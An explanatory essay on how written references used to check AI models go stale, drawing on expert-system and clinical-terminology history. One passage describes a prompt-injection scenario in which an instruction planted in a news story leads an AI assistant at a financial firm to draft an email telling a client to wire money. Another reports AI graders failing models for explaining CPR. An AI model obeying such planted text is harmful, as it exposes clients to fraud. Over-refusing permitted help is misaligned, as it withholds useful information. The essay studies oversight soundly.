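# Why hand-maintained specifications go stale and what that means for AI oversight

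## What it means to check a learned model against a written reference

A learned model is a computer system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that people wrote. To build a spam filter, for example, developers can start with emails that people have labelled as spam or not spam, and the training process finds patterns in them that also sort new emails. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn in a related way, by predicting the next piece of text over an enormous body of writing. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) contrast this kind of machine learning with an approach in which human experts encode rules, facts and relationships. A knowledge base stores such rules and facts in a form that a program can use. An expert system is a program that reasons from a knowledge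 base to do some of a specialist's work.

Anyone who doubts an expert system's advice can look up the rule behind it. A learned model has no list of rules to look up, so people usually check it by comparing its output with a written reference. This can be any written standard, such as a set of correct answers, a dictionary of drug names, a medical guideline, or a company's account of how its chatbot should behave. Some references record facts, while others are specifications, which state what a system should do.

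Kumar and Jha (2026), in *The Missing Layer*, argue that most AI oversight depends on having a specification. Software that blocks forbidden actions needs a statement of what is forbidden, an evaluation needs a threshold for acceptable behaviour, and a system that calls in a human needs a written trigger for doing so. In their scenario, an AI assistant at a financial firm reads the news and drafts emails to clients. An attacker plants an instruction in a news story, the assistant drafts an email telling a client to wire money, and a busy manager sends it. Although the firm logged every step, it had no written rule that news text may inform a summary but may not produce advice to act.

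Written references seem most useful when the overseer knows less than the model. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) repeats a 2022 definition of it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. A person who could not have answered a hard question can still check whether a model's answer matches the stored one, but would have trouble noticing that the stored answer is out of date.

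### Three forms of the comparison

One form of check is a rule that inspects each of the model's outputs before anyone uses it. Engineers call such rules guardrails, and the survey *Safeguarding large language models* describes them as programmable, rule-based systems between users and a model. Hakim, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*, built one for drug safety reports from the pharmaceutical company GSK. A language model translated Japanese reports of suspected side effects into English prose. The rule searched both texts for drug names, using the company's drug dictionary, and for medical terms, using MedDRA, a standard vocabulary for drug regulation. If the Japanese report mentions only paracetamol and the English version mentions ibuprofen, the lists of drug names differ, and the system is designed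 to pull the case out of normal processing for correction or human review.

The rule relies only on the dictionaries, so it cannot catch a slightly misspelled drug name, which matches no entry. It would also miss a drug that reached the market after the last dictionary update. If the model dropped that drug from the English text, the rule would find it in neither text and would not flag the omission.

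To check a model against an answer key, researchers ask it a fixed set of questions, compare each answer with a stored one, and report the share that match. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from SelfAware, a 2023 test set that draws on older collections of questions. SelfAware lists China as the country with the most people. The correct answer is now India, so a model that answers "India" is marked wrong.

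Many standards can't be checked by matching words, so a grader, human or AI, reads a document and judges whether the output fits it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this with its Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. In one test, a developer has set up the model as "HaikuBot", which must answer every message with a single haiku, and a user asks for three romantic haiku to choose from. A second model grades the reply using the Model Spec, the conversation, and a short note that defines compliance in this case as one haiku and nothing else. It scores the reply from 1 to 7 five times, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as a pass. Researchers also labelled sample replies by hand to check that the notes led to the right verdicts.

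Each of these procedures measures how closely an output agrees with a written reference. An output can agree with the reference and still be wrong, for example because the reference is out of date.

### How a reference goes stale

An entry in a reference is stale if people accepted it as correct when it was written but it is no longer correct. *A Realism-Based Approach to the Evolution of Biomedical Ontologies* (Ceusters and Smith, 2006) describes how this happens in medical ontologies, which are structured vocabularies of the things in a field and the relations between them. It gives three reasons why a sound entry may need to change: the world has changed, scientific understanding of the world has changed, or the maintainers have reassessed what is relevant to the ontology's purpose.

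India overtaking China is a change in the world, but a specification can also go stale because knowledge changes. *How the gene ontology evolves* (Leonelli, Diehl and colleagues, 2011) documents revisions to the Gene Ontology, a shared biological vocabulary that dates from 1999. The ontology's definition of "cytoskeleton", the internal scaffolding of a cell, used to cover only eukaryotic cells, the kind with a nucleus that plants and animals have. Biologists then found such scaffolding in bacteria, and the ontology's curators deleted the word "eukaryotic". The definition had always been too narrow, but it agreed with the textbooks when the curators wrote it, so staleness has to depend on what people accepted at the time rather than on what was true.

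An entry can become wrong when the purpose of a reference changes, even if neither the world nor the science has changed. The Gene Ontology used to place a certain group of enzyme complexes, which help produce a cell's energy, inside the mitochondrion, a compartment that bacteria lack. This was accurate for organisms with mitochondria, but not for bacteria, which have similar complexes in the fluid of the cell. When the curators extended the ontology to bacteria, they renamed the old term and added two new ones.

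Ceusters and Smith point out that the quality of an ontology can fall while the ontology itself stays the same, so an entry can go stale without any edit to the file. An edit also doesn't show that an entry was stale, because maintainers remove duplicates and fix slips too. Ceusters and Smith complained that new versions came with very little information about the reasons for changes. SNOMED CT, a large clinical terminology (a controlled list of medical concepts, each with a permanent code, for use in health records), publishes a change history with its releases. But *Would SNOMED CT benefit from realism-based ontology evolution?* found that this history only partly separates changes in reality from changes in understanding. The number of edits is therefore a poor guide to how fast a reference goes stale.

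Two other faults can look like staleness but are present from the first day. One is incompleteness, where the reference never covered the matter at issue. Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026), in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, ran five sets of fixed checks alongside clinical language models, then asked an emergency physician to review 50 outputs blind. Thirty of the outputs had passed the checks, and the physician rated 5 of those 30 as potentially harmful. All 5 contained errors of clinical reasoning, such as a misread laboratory result, that the checks were never designed to catch. One reviewer and 30 cases are too few to establish how often this happens, but they show that an output can pass every check and still endanger a patient.

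The other is mistaken construction, where the reference covers the matter but gets it wrong from the start. The Gene Ontology's curators first filed serotonin secretion under both hormone secretion and neurotransmitter secretion, because those were the only roles they had considered. This was wrong because serotonin also takes part in inflammation, where it acts on cells that are not neurons. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in OpenAI's Model Spec. Its clause on preventing imminent harm asks for a disclaimer and generic advice, and AI graders applying the clause failed several models for explaining how to perform CPR. Ahmed and colleagues blame both the clause's wording and the graders, which followed the wording at the expense of its aim.

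Badly built entries and stale ones need different remedies. A good correction can fix a badly built entry permanently, but a reference keeps going stale as long as the world, the science or its purpose keeps changing, so someone has to update it for as long as it is in use. The line between the two problems is not always sharp. A drug dictionary that was complete in January but lacks a drug approved in June is stale as a list, even if every entry in it is still right.

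### Four cases, two of them misleading

A model's answer may be right or wrong, and the reference may be current or stale, which makes four cases. The question about the most populous country can illustrate all four.

| Case | Model's answer | Stored answer | What the overseer sees | Is the verdict sound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model right, reference current | India | India | Pass | Yes |
| Model wrong, reference current | China | India | Fail | Yes |
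| Model right, reference stale | India | China | Fail | No: a false alarm |
| Model wrong, reference stale | China | China | Pass | No: a missed alarm |

The overseer sees only a pass or a fail, and either result can come from a current reference or a stale one. If the reference is stale, a correct model fails and a model that gives the same outdated answer as the reference passes. A model that gives a different wrong answer, such as "Brazil", fails whether the reference is stale or current.

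Suppose a test has 100 questions and the stored answers to 20 of them are stale. A model that gives today's correct answer every time scores 80, while a model that has learned nothing since the key was written, but makes no other mistakes, scores 100. Anyone choosing by score would choose the outdated model. These numbers are invented, but in the tests that Jiang and colleagues ran, outdated keys penalised up-to-date answers on roughly 8% to 24% of the questions whose answers change over time, depending on the model and the test.

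The missed alarm is the harder of the two mistakes to find, because few people investigate a pass. When a model fails, someone is more likely to check the result and may discover that the key is wrong. One reason to expect the model and the key to share an error is that the model may have learned from texts about as old as the key. Another is that some tests include outdated information in the material they give the model. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, comes with passages for the model to read. Jiang and colleagues found that outdated passages pulled models towards obsolete answers, which the equally old key then counted as correct.

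A stale reference can lead developers to misjudge a model, and if they also train on the results of their checks, it can change how the model behaves. Anthropic, for instance, treats the constitution it has written for its Claude models as the final authority on how they should behave, and has Claude use it to rank possible responses for training. If part of such a document were stale, training could make the model follow that part more closely, and the next check against the same document would then show an improvement.

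A behaviour document can also be newer than the model being checked against it. Guo and Wolfe expected newer OpenAI models to score somewhat better simply because the Model Spec had changed since the company trained the older ones. An older model can fail a clause added after its training ended. Such a failure shows that the model doesn't meet today's standard, but it is weak evidence that the original training went wrong.

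### Why old expert systems and medical vocabularies are useful evidence

A single verdict does not show which of the four cases produced it. The maintainers of a reference can hardly tell either, because they believe each version's entries are right when they publish it. Ceusters and Smith therefore use each new version to assess, partially and in hindsight, the version before it. This approach can detect staleness only in retrospect, and measuring it requires a long series of versions.

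The references that people use to check language models seldom have a long maintenance record. The oldest of the five tests that Jiang and colleagues examined dates from 2017, and nobody has systematically updated any of the five. Older knowledge systems provide more evidence about upkeep. Expert systems go back to the 1970s and the Gene Ontology to 1999, and the maintainers of SNOMED CT publish successive releases with a record of what changed. For some of these systems, there is evidence of how much work upkeep required as well as how the contents decayed. Similar systems are also used to check language models. Hakim and colleagues, for example, built their check on a language model partly from MedDRA, a medical vocabulary that people have to maintain.

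The analogy is limited because people mostly used these older systems to act or to encode information, and seldom to grade another system. The European Commission cites early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which drew conclusions from a patient's symptoms, and Ceusters and Smith describe ontologies as tools for annotation and automated reasoning. A stale entry in such a system leads to bad advice or a badly coded record, which a doctor seeing the patient might notice. In an answer key, it leads to a wrong verdict on a model, and often there is nothing else to check that verdict against. The history of these older systems is therefore better evidence of how quickly written entries go stale, and of what it takes to keep them correct, than of how often an outdated reference will cause a bad model to pass or a good one to fail.

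## What it took to maintain two large expert systems

Two expert systems that began in the 1970s have unusually detailed records of their upkeep. XCON, also known as R1, worked out how to assemble computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). INTERNIST-1, which its developers later rebuilt as Quick Medical Reference (QMR), suggested diagnoses to doctors. XCON's knowledge base consisted mostly of instructions for what to do in a given situation, while QMR's consisted mostly of descriptions of diseases. This difference affected the work of editing each knowledge base when the knowledge changed.

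### How a production rule works

XCON's instructions were production rules. Each rule pairs a set of conditions with a set of actions, which the program may carry out when all the conditions hold. The program keeps the facts of the current job in a store called working memory. *R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes the cycle that drives the program, which McDermott built at Carnegie Mellon University. In each cycle, the program finds every rule whose conditions match the facts in working memory and carries out the actions of one of those rules. It then searches again, because the actions have changed the facts.

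Here is an invented rule for configuring a computer:

> IF the current step is placing disk drives, a drive has no place yet, and a cabinet has a free slot and at least 5 amps of spare power,
>
> THEN put the drive in that cabinet and subtract one from its free slots and 5 amps from its spare power.

Suppose a customer orders three drives and one cabinet, which has two free slots and 12 amps to spare. The rule matches, and the program places the first drive, leaving one slot and 7 amps. The rule matches again, and the program places the second drive, leaving no slots and 2 amps. The rule can't match for the third drive because no slot is free. Now a different rule can apply, which adds a cabinet to the order when a drive has no place and no cabinet has a free slot. The program records the new cabinet as a fact in working memory and can then place the third drive.

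Nobody had to write out that sequence in advance, which is much of the appeal of production rules. A developer can add a rule without rewriting a master procedure, because each rule includes the conditions for applying it. In 1981, when R1 was about two years old, McDermott wrote in *The Formative Years* that adding knowledge to the program was straightforward once he had got it out of the experts.

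### From 250 rules to thousands

DEC let customers choose their own components, so most systems it sold were one of a kind. A typical order had about 90 parts, including cabinets, disk drives and cables, and customers often left out something the machine needed. Technical editors checked the orders by hand. In *R1 And Beyond*, an insider's account from 1984, Polit describes this work as a bottleneck that DEC had repeatedly failed to automate.

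McDermott's prototype took about three person-months to build. It had some 250 rules and could configure simple orders. He then showed DEC's specialists its output on harder orders, and they pointed out the mistakes. For each mistake, he found the rule responsible and either modified it or split it into two rules for situations the program had been treating as the same. He had guessed that the prototype held half the knowledge it needed. Five months later the program had about 750 rules, so the special situations had taken twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

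DEC tested the program in late 1979 by giving it 50 recent orders and having six experts check the results. They found 12 mistakes. After McDermott and a DEC engineer corrected them, the program configured all the orders correctly. DEC began using it regularly in January 1980.

Most of the engineers in DEC's new maintenance group had no background in AI, and none knew the language in which McDermott had written XCON's rules. According to Polit, they needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain the program themselves. When DEC acquired XSEL, a related program for sales staff, XCON's maintainers had no time for it, so the company had to train other people. It eventually set up a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship, mainly to produce people who could support such systems. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost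 of an expert system.

Meanwhile the rule base kept growing. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) puts it at 6,200 rules after seven years, and the University of Auckland's course notes, *Configuring the Computer System*, give a higher figure for the following year.

| Date | Number of rules | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | McDermott |
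| September 1979 | about 750 | McDermott |
| June 1980 | 772 | McDermott |
| About 1981, when DEC took over upkeep | about 1,000 | Polit |
| 1984 | 2,500 | Polit |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |
| September 1988 | 10,129 | University of Auckland |

The last jump is so steep that the two sources may have counted different things. Some of the growth came from a wider task. The first version configured only one model, the VAX-11/780, but by 1984 XCON handled every VAX-11 computer that DEC made in the United States, as well as some other machines.

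As the system grew, its existing rules kept changing too. Soloway and colleagues reported that about half of the rules changed every year, which for 6,200 rules is around 3,100 a year, or 60 a week. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) cites a DEC estimate of 40–50%, but that estimate comes from a publication by Bachant, one of Soloway's coauthors, so it is not independent confirmation. Both figures are edit rates, which count changes made for any reason, including to cover more machines. The decay rate, the share of correct rules that became stale, would therefore be lower.

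### Why one new product meant many edits

The Auckland notes reproduce an English translation of a real XCON rule from *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, a 1989 account by DEC's own team. The rule has fourteen conditions and five actions, and helps decide whether one kind of disk drive can go into a cabinet. One condition excludes five named computer models. If DEC had launched a sixth model that needed the same exclusion, a maintainer would have had to add its name to this rule and every other rule with a similar list. If the maintainer had missed one, XCON would have applied that rule to a machine it did not fit.

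The invented rule shows how the edits spread. Suppose the company starts to sell a tall drive that needs two adjacent slots and 8 amps. A maintainer would have to do at least the following:

1. Add the new drive to the parts database, with its height and power needs.
2. Restrict the existing placement rule to ordinary drives. It assumes one slot and 5 amps, so it would otherwise assign the tall drive a space that is too small.
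3. Write a new placement rule for tall drives.
4. Change the rule that adds a cabinet. That rule applies only when no slot is free, so if one slot remains, the tall drive doesn't fit and the program doesn't add a cabinet either.
5. Check the rules that choose cables and draw the assembly diagrams, in case they also assume that a drive fills one slot.

The edits so far follow from facts about the drive, but the order of the steps causes further trouble. If the program places the ordinary drives first, it may leave two free slots in different cabinets, where a tall drive can't use them. The maintainer can prevent this by adding a condition to the rule for ordinary drives, so that it applies only when no tall drive is still waiting. This condition serves only to delay the rule and has nothing to do with where an ordinary drive fits.

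Suppose the maintainer forgot step 4. An order arrives with one tall drive, one ordinary drive and one free slot. The tall drive doesn't fit, and the program doesn't add a cabinet. The ordinary drive would fit, but its rule can't run until the tall drive has been placed, so the program places neither. Before the edit, it would have placed the ordinary drive.

XCON's real rule contains several conditions of this kind. One holds the rule back until the program has dealt with all the drives on a different type of connection. Another makes it wait for drives whose controllers sit closer to the processor, and a third makes it wait until another type of cabinet has no suitable space left. Anyone reading the conditions alone would struggle to tell which describe the hardware and which control timing, and the published version explains almost every condition in a comment beside it. UT Austin's *OPS-5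 Rules* gives a made-up rule in XCON's style, points out how much of it concerns control, and calls this typical of the language.

Some of the order in which rules ran was not written in any condition. When several rules matched at once, the language had built-in methods for choosing between them, and XCON relied heavily on one that favoured special cases. If one rule matched all the facts that another matched and at least one more, the program chose the rule that matched more facts, on the assumption that it fit the situation more closely. For example, if rule A matches facts about a drive, a cabinet and a controller, and rule B matches only the drive and the cabinet, rule A goes first. If a maintainer then adds conditions about the controller and a cable to rule B, rule B goes first whenever both match, even though rule A has not changed.

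In 1980, when XCON had 772 rules, McDermott calculated that, on average, three different rules could come immediately before any given rule and three immediately after it. Neumann's *Configuration Expert Systems* (1988) examined XCON and three other configuration programs. According to a summary of his analysis in *The Second AI Winter*, a chapter of KubeDojo's online history of AI, developers were by then finding it increasingly hard to make the rules fire in the proper order. Some rules also served more than one situation, and editing them could obscure their original purpose.

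### What RIME changed

DEC responded with a new rule language called RIME ("R1's Implicit Made Explicit") and began writing XCON's successor in it. The old rules controlled the order of work through scattered conditions such as "no tall drive is still waiting". RIME gave developers a standard structure for stating how the program should choose its next step. A maintainer could state in one place how to decide which drive goes first, and use the placement rules only to describe where drives fit.

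The project also divided the rules into modules. Wright and colleagues explain that DEC's product knowledge had become too complex for any one person to maintain, and that modules let each maintainer specialise in part of it.

The evidence that RIME made XCON easier to maintain is weaker than the evidence that XCON was hard to maintain. Soloway and colleagues assessed the "potential for enhanced maintainability" while DEC was still writing the new system, so their assessment was a forecast. A stronger test would have had maintainers make the same product changes in both versions, then compared the hours they spent and the faults they introduced. At best, RIME could make each change easier and safer, but it could not slow the product launches that made changes necessary.

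PROSE, a system that configured telephone equipment at AT&T, gives some reason to think that the form of the knowledge matters. Wright and colleagues, who built it, found that some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast as DEC's. PROSE kept its product knowledge as statements about which configurations are valid, with very little about the order of work. For instance, two kinds of circuit pack share the seven slots on one type of shelf, so their combined number cannot exceed seven. When a developer added a statement that contradicted the rest, the software often detected the contradiction before anyone used the result. With a little help, product experts could read the statements and correct misunderstandings.

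Because these statements did not depend on a procedure, PROSE could also use them to check configurations that customers had worked out for themselves. Overseeing AI calls for the same kind of reference, one that can be used to check work produced elsewhere. Wright and colleagues, describing their own product, reported that specifications for one type of equipment used to take seven to fourteen days to reach the factory, and that PROSE could deliver a valid order at the push of a button. That saving was in processing orders, not in maintaining the knowledge base. PROSE shows that such a design could cope with rapid change, but not how much cheaper it was to maintain than XCON.

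### QMR kept descriptions of diseases

INTERNIST-1 began at the University of Pittsburgh in the early 1970s. Jack Myers, a celebrated diagnostician, supplied its medical knowledge, and Harry Pople designed its reasoning. Miller (2010), who joined the project as a medical student in 1973, recounts its development in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*.

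The team first tried to have the program reason from the causes of disease, but they gave up on this approach after a year because the search took too long. They turned to disease profiles. A profile lists the findings, such as symptoms and laboratory results, that doctors have reported in patients with a disease, and gives two numbers for each finding. The evoking strength, from 0 to 5, is how strongly the finding points to this disease. The frequency, from 1 to 5, is how often patients with the disease have the finding.

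In the profile for alcoholic hepatitis, fever has an evoking strength of 0 because it occurs in too many other illnesses to be much help in choosing between diagnoses. Its frequency is 4 because most patients have it. Mallory bodies, an abnormality visible in a liver biopsy, score 3 on both measures because alcoholic hepatitis is their most common cause and roughly half of patients have them.

If new research showed that fever was less common in the disease, an editor would lower the 4. The profile contained no instructions about when to consider fever, so the edit could not disrupt a sequence of steps. A separate program used the profiles to rank possible diagnoses. Miller contrasts this with MYCIN, an expert system for infectious diseases whose rules mixed medical facts with instructions about what to do. That mixture hindered another researcher who wanted to use MYCIN's knowledge for teaching.

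The entries still depended on each other, even with facts separated from procedure. A new finding in one profile might belong in others, and because the program compared diseases, a change to one profile could lower the ranking of a different diagnosis. The team therefore kept its test cases, about 2,000 over two decades, and every two to three years reran the textbook cases among them to make sure recent edits had done no harm.

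The team worked on the knowledge base almost daily. When the program missed a diagnosis that a biopsy or autopsy had confirmed, a clinician looked for a gap in the knowledge base, but filled it only if published research supported the change. Myers refused to adjust entries just to improve the program's results on particular cases. A finding could enter a profile only if two separate groups had reported it from patients they had seen themselves. The team also reviewed the literature on each disease again every five to ten years, or sooner if something important appeared. Legionnaires' disease, for example, was new in 1976, so its first profile relied on isolated case reports. Larger studies came out around 1979, and Myers rebuilt the profile from scratch in 1980.

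Compiling a profile was skilled work that meant reading 50 to 250 articles, usually over two to four weeks full-time, before a group review led by Myers. Miller estimates that building and maintaining the knowledge base took about 50 person-years. He and his colleagues had earlier described QMR as covering about 600 disorders, with an average of 85 findings each. At two to four weeks each, the initial profiles alone would have taken roughly 25 to 50 person-years, so construction probably took up much of the total, although these estimates are too rough to separate it from upkeep.

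In the 1980s Pople designed a more ambitious program that could take account of how severe an illness was and how it developed over time, but it needed much richer profiles. Myers said that he had already put ten years of work into the existing ones and did not have another hundred to give. He and Miller kept the profiles as they were and built QMR around them.

### What the 1995 study measured

In *Evaluation of Long-Term Maintenance of a Large Medical Knowledge Base*, Giuse, Giuse and Miller (1995) measured how much an expert system's knowledge changed, whereas most accounts rely on the maintainers' estimates. They asked five physicians who had not helped create the knowledge base to independently update a total of 15 QMR disease profiles. A review group revised every submission, and the researchers compared the final version of each profile with the original.

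The reviewers changed 16% of all entries, but the share varied widely between profiles and reached 95% in one. Most often, they changed a finding's frequency or added a new finding. Laboratory findings changed much more often than symptoms, medical history or physical examination results. The main reason for the changes was new evidence in the medical literature.

This is good evidence that parts of the same knowledge base can go out of date at very different speeds. A maintainer who reviewed every entry on the same schedule would waste time on the stable ones and update some laboratory findings too late. Miller sees a similar difference between whole subjects. He puts the half-life of knowledge about the best treatments at a few years, but thinks that the possible findings in an untreated disease change over decades or centuries. The team had picked a part of medicine that changes slowly,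 partly because it had the resources to keep up with it.

The 16% covers all the differences that had built up since the original entries, and the time since those entries varied between profiles, so it is not an annual rate. It also includes refinements, such as moving a frequency from 3 to 4, and new entries that filled gaps, so it does not mean that 16% of the entries were wrong. The physicians cited literature going back to 1944, so some of their evidence was probably available when the profiles were first written.

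Miller estimates that the known findings for a typical disease change by about 1–3% a year. At that rate, changing 16% of the entries would take roughly 5 to 16 years if no entry changed twice. That fits a project that had been writing profiles since 1973, but Miller also co-wrote the 1995 study, so the two figures are not independent.

The gap between QMR's 1–3% and XCON's 50% can't be credited to QMR's disease profiles alone, because the two systems' subjects differed as much as their formats. DEC brought out new products constantly, while the symptoms of hepatitis stayed much the same. PROSE, which covered rapidly changing products, needed frequent edits even though its knowledge base was descriptive. Storing descriptions can make an edit easier, but how often edits are needed depends largely on the subject.

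### Whether upkeep killed expert systems

Interest in expert systems collapsed at the end of the 1980s, and people often blame the cost of maintaining them. KubeDojo argues that the slump came because "organizations discovered what it cost to keep reasoning systems alive". XCON is the usual example, and it was certainly expensive to maintain. DEC would hardly have created a new language and started again if the old rules had been easy to change.

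XCON nevertheless kept working while its rules changed. Soloway and colleagues called its performance satisfactory in the same abstract that reports the 50% figure. Lecture notes from Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* credit it with 80,000 orders by 1986, an accuracy of 95–98%, and savings of 25 million dollars a year. The University of Auckland notes repeat DEC's claim of about 40 million dollars a year, mostly from avoiding mistakes. These sums are second-hand, and nobody can calculate the net benefit without a matching figure for upkeep. Even so, they suggest that DEC considered XCON well worth maintaining.

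DEC also had an advantage that many users of written references lack, because its technicians had to build what XCON specified. An invalid configuration cannot be assembled, so technicians would discover a missing cable or an impossible placement in the factory, where someone could trace it to a rule. Maintainers kept hearing about errors, which may well explain both the fast editing and the high accuracy.

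The best-known accounts of XCON don't establish why DEC eventually stopped using it, because McDermott, Polit, Soloway and the 1989 DEC team all wrote while the company was still investing in the system. They document that XCON was becoming harder to change, which is a plausible reason for retiring it.

The end of QMR is a little better documented, and Miller doesn't attribute it to upkeep. Once the program had matured, research agencies no longer saw further work on it as research, so it needed another source of money. In 1990 a former team member founded a company to sell it, and First Databank, part of the Hearst Corporation, later bought that company. Sales eventually faltered, and by the time of Miller's history nobody was selling QMR. Miller hypothesizes that the buyers had too little training. At medical meetings he had seen that capable doctors could not use the program productively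 after an hour's lecture and needed individual practice. This is one insider's opinion, which he doesn't test against other explanations, such as cost.

INTERNIST-1 had already been replaced for more practical reasons. A doctor needed 60 to 90 minutes to enter and run a single case, and only people with access to a particular computing facility at Stanford could use the program. The profiles were separate from the program, so they survived the change.

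KubeDojo itself lists several troubles in the wider industry that had little to do with rules going out of date. The US defence research agency DARPA raised its funding for expert systems to 5.2 million dollars in 1988, then cut it to 3 million by 1990. Symbolics, which made specialised computers for AI work, laid off 225 of its 640 employees in 1988 as customers switched to cheaper general-purpose workstations. Some hand-built projects, such as the common-sense knowledge base Cyc, continued for decades. Upkeep very likely made expert systems harder to justify when money grew tight, but the record does not show that it was the main cause of their decline.

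Ripple-down rules are further evidence that large rule bases don't inevitably become unmanageable. The computer scientist Paul Compton and his colleagues in Sydney developed the method so that specialists could correct a system during their ordinary work. Suppose a laboratory program adds the comment "suggests an underactive thyroid" to every report with a raised level of a certain hormone. A pathologist checking the reports notices that one patient started thyroid treatment only last week, which makes the comment misleading. The pathologist writes a better comment, and the program shows the new case beside the one that prompted the original rule. The pathologist then picks out a relevant difference, here the recent treatment.

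The program attaches the new rule to the old one as an exception and checks it only when the old rule has applied. Reports on patients without recent treatment get the same comment as before. Because the program places the new rule, the pathologist does not have to work out where it belongs in a sequence, which was the hard part of editing XCON.

The Australian company Pacific Knowledge Systems sells software of this kind to pathology laboratories. *Experience with Ripple-Down Rules* (Compton, Peters and colleagues, 2006) reports usage data from one laboratory. Over 29 months, its pathologists added more than 16,000 rules while the software interpreted about six million cases, or roughly one new rule for every 375 cases. That is more rules than XCON accumulated in its first decade, and the pathologists added them alongside their normal duties. The method still depends on a specialist noticing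 that a comment is wrong. If medical opinion shifts but the old comment still looks reasonable to the person checking it, nobody will write the exception.

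## How clinical terminologies change from release to release

The pathologists who wrote ripple-down rules were correcting software that only their own laboratory used. SNOMED CT has users in more than 80 countries, so its editors make changes centrally and record them for everyone else to follow. The record goes back to 2002, when the first release merged an American terminology with a British one. SNOMED International, which owns SNOMED CT, now publishes a new version every month. The December 2025 version had more than 378,000 concepts (Lee, Minshall and Lau, 2026, *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework*).

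### Concepts, codes, descriptions and relationships

A concept in SNOMED CT is a single clinical idea, such as bacterial sepsis. Each concept has a numeric code (10001005 for bacterial sepsis) that a hospital's computer can store in a patient's record. Its descriptions are a fully specified name, which fixes the concept's meaning, and synonyms that a doctor might type. The fully specified name ends with a tag, as in "Bacterial sepsis (disorder)", because the same word can stand for different things. "Hematoma (disorder)" is a patient's condition, while "Hematoma (morphologic abnormality)" is the abnormal tissue that defines it.

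Relationships connect the concepts. Bacterial sepsis is a kind of sepsis and a kind of bacterial infectious disease, which is in turn a kind of infectious disease. A researcher who searches for every patient with an infectious disease will therefore find the patients with bacterial sepsis without listing that code. Other relationships record defining features, such as ethanol as the cause of a disorder.

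### The life of a change

Editors add a concept when, for example, a new drug appears or a user asks for a missing diagnosis. They can later redefine it by editing its relationships or rewording its name, without changing its code. They can also withdraw it from current use, which SNOMED International calls inactivation. The withdrawn concept and its code stay on file so that people can still read old records.

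An editor who withdraws a concept must choose a reason from a fixed list. SNOMED International's *Changes to Components* sets out which kinds of link to a replacement, called historical associations, go with each reason. For example, a duplicate must have a "same as" link to exactly one other concept, while a concept whose meaning nobody can determine gets no link.

In January 2007 SNOMED CT's editors withdrew the bacterium *Ehrlichia risticii* as outdated, added *Neorickettsia risticii*, and linked the old concept to the new one as "replaced by". *Would SNOMED CT benefit from realism-based ontology evolution?* points out that nothing in the release explained whether the organism had changed or only its classification. It was the classification, which a 2001 recommendation from outside SNOMED CT had said should be changed because it was flawed. The old entry stayed in use for at least five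 years after that recommendation. The date of a withdrawal shows when the editors acted, which can be long after the entry went stale.

### When a code stays the same but its meaning shifts

In 1998 the medical informatics researcher James Cimino published twelve requirements for medical vocabularies, which Lee and colleagues describe as foundational. One of them, concept permanence, requires that a code's meaning never change. If medical knowledge changes, editors should withdraw the code and create another. Otherwise, a change to the terminology would silently change what old patient records mean.

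SNOMED International accepts this principle. According to its *Versioning*, the fully specified name carries a concept's meaning, so editors may improve the concept's relationships as long as they preserve what the name means. *Expanding Evolutionary Terminology Auditing with Historic Formal and Linguistic Intensions* (Ceusters and Mullin, 2019) checked whether the names had kept their meanings across 34 versions, from January 2002 to July 2018.

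Researchers found that some codes had not kept their meaning from one release to the next. The editors had renamed "Number of previous abortions" as "Number of previous induced termination of pregnancy" without changing the code. Doctors sometimes use "abortion" for miscarriages too, so a record of two miscarriages could now be taken to mean two induced terminations. In 2018 the editors also changed more than 300 drug names from "containing" a drug to "containing only" it, and then to "containing precisely" a certain amount. A tablet that combines the drug with another one fits the first name but not the second.

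Only 19% of the name changes came with a recorded reason. Ceusters and Mullin wrote 99 text-replacement rules to set aside harmless rewordings, such as "HLA" for "human leukocyte antigen", and still had more than 48,000 changes left to read. In a random sample of 200 concepts with such changes, they found 15 whose meaning had clearly shifted. That share suggests roughly a few thousand shifts in all, though the sample is small. Software that compares codes can't detect these shifts, because the code doesn't change.

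### Why editors withdraw concepts

Between 2002 and 2009, SNOMED CT's editors withdrew 9,711 concepts as duplicates, 5,829 as ambiguous, 1,348 as outdated and 1,204 as mistaken. Lee and colleagues give a more recent count of all withdrawn concepts with a recorded reason.

| Recorded reason | Withdrawn 2002–2009 | On file in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | 9,711 | 38,888 |
| Ambiguous | 5,829 | 32,800 |
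| Outdated | 1,348 | 9,041 |
| Mistaken | 1,204 | 2,545 |
| Moved elsewhere | no figure | 22,433 |
| Against editorial policy | no figure | 15,807 |
| Of limited value | no figure | 12,869 |
| Derived from a classification | no figure | 9,011 |
| Meaning unknown | no figure | 415 |

Duplicates and ambiguous concepts make up 86% of the withdrawals in the first column. Outdated concepts make up about 7% there and about 6% of the total in the second column. A second code for the same disease is a fault from the day someone adds it, whatever happens in medicine afterwards, and much of the change in SNOMED CT repairs such faults.

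*Analyzing SNOMED CT's Historical Data* (2016) counted 105,313 inactive concepts, about a quarter of the total. Many of these were never in active use, so the count overstates how much of the vocabulary went stale in 14 years. In SNOMED CT's early years, Britain was still adding to its older Read codes, and SNOMED CT had to include every code ever issued, even the duplicates. Thousands of concepts were therefore already withdrawn when they were added.

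Ceusters and Mullin's figures avoid this problem because they cover only concepts that were active in at least one version. Of these 403,360 concepts, 84% were still active in July 2018, so the editors had withdrawn about 16% over sixteen and a half years, or roughly 1% a year for all reasons together. The true annual rate would be somewhat higher because the editors added many of the concepts partway through the period.

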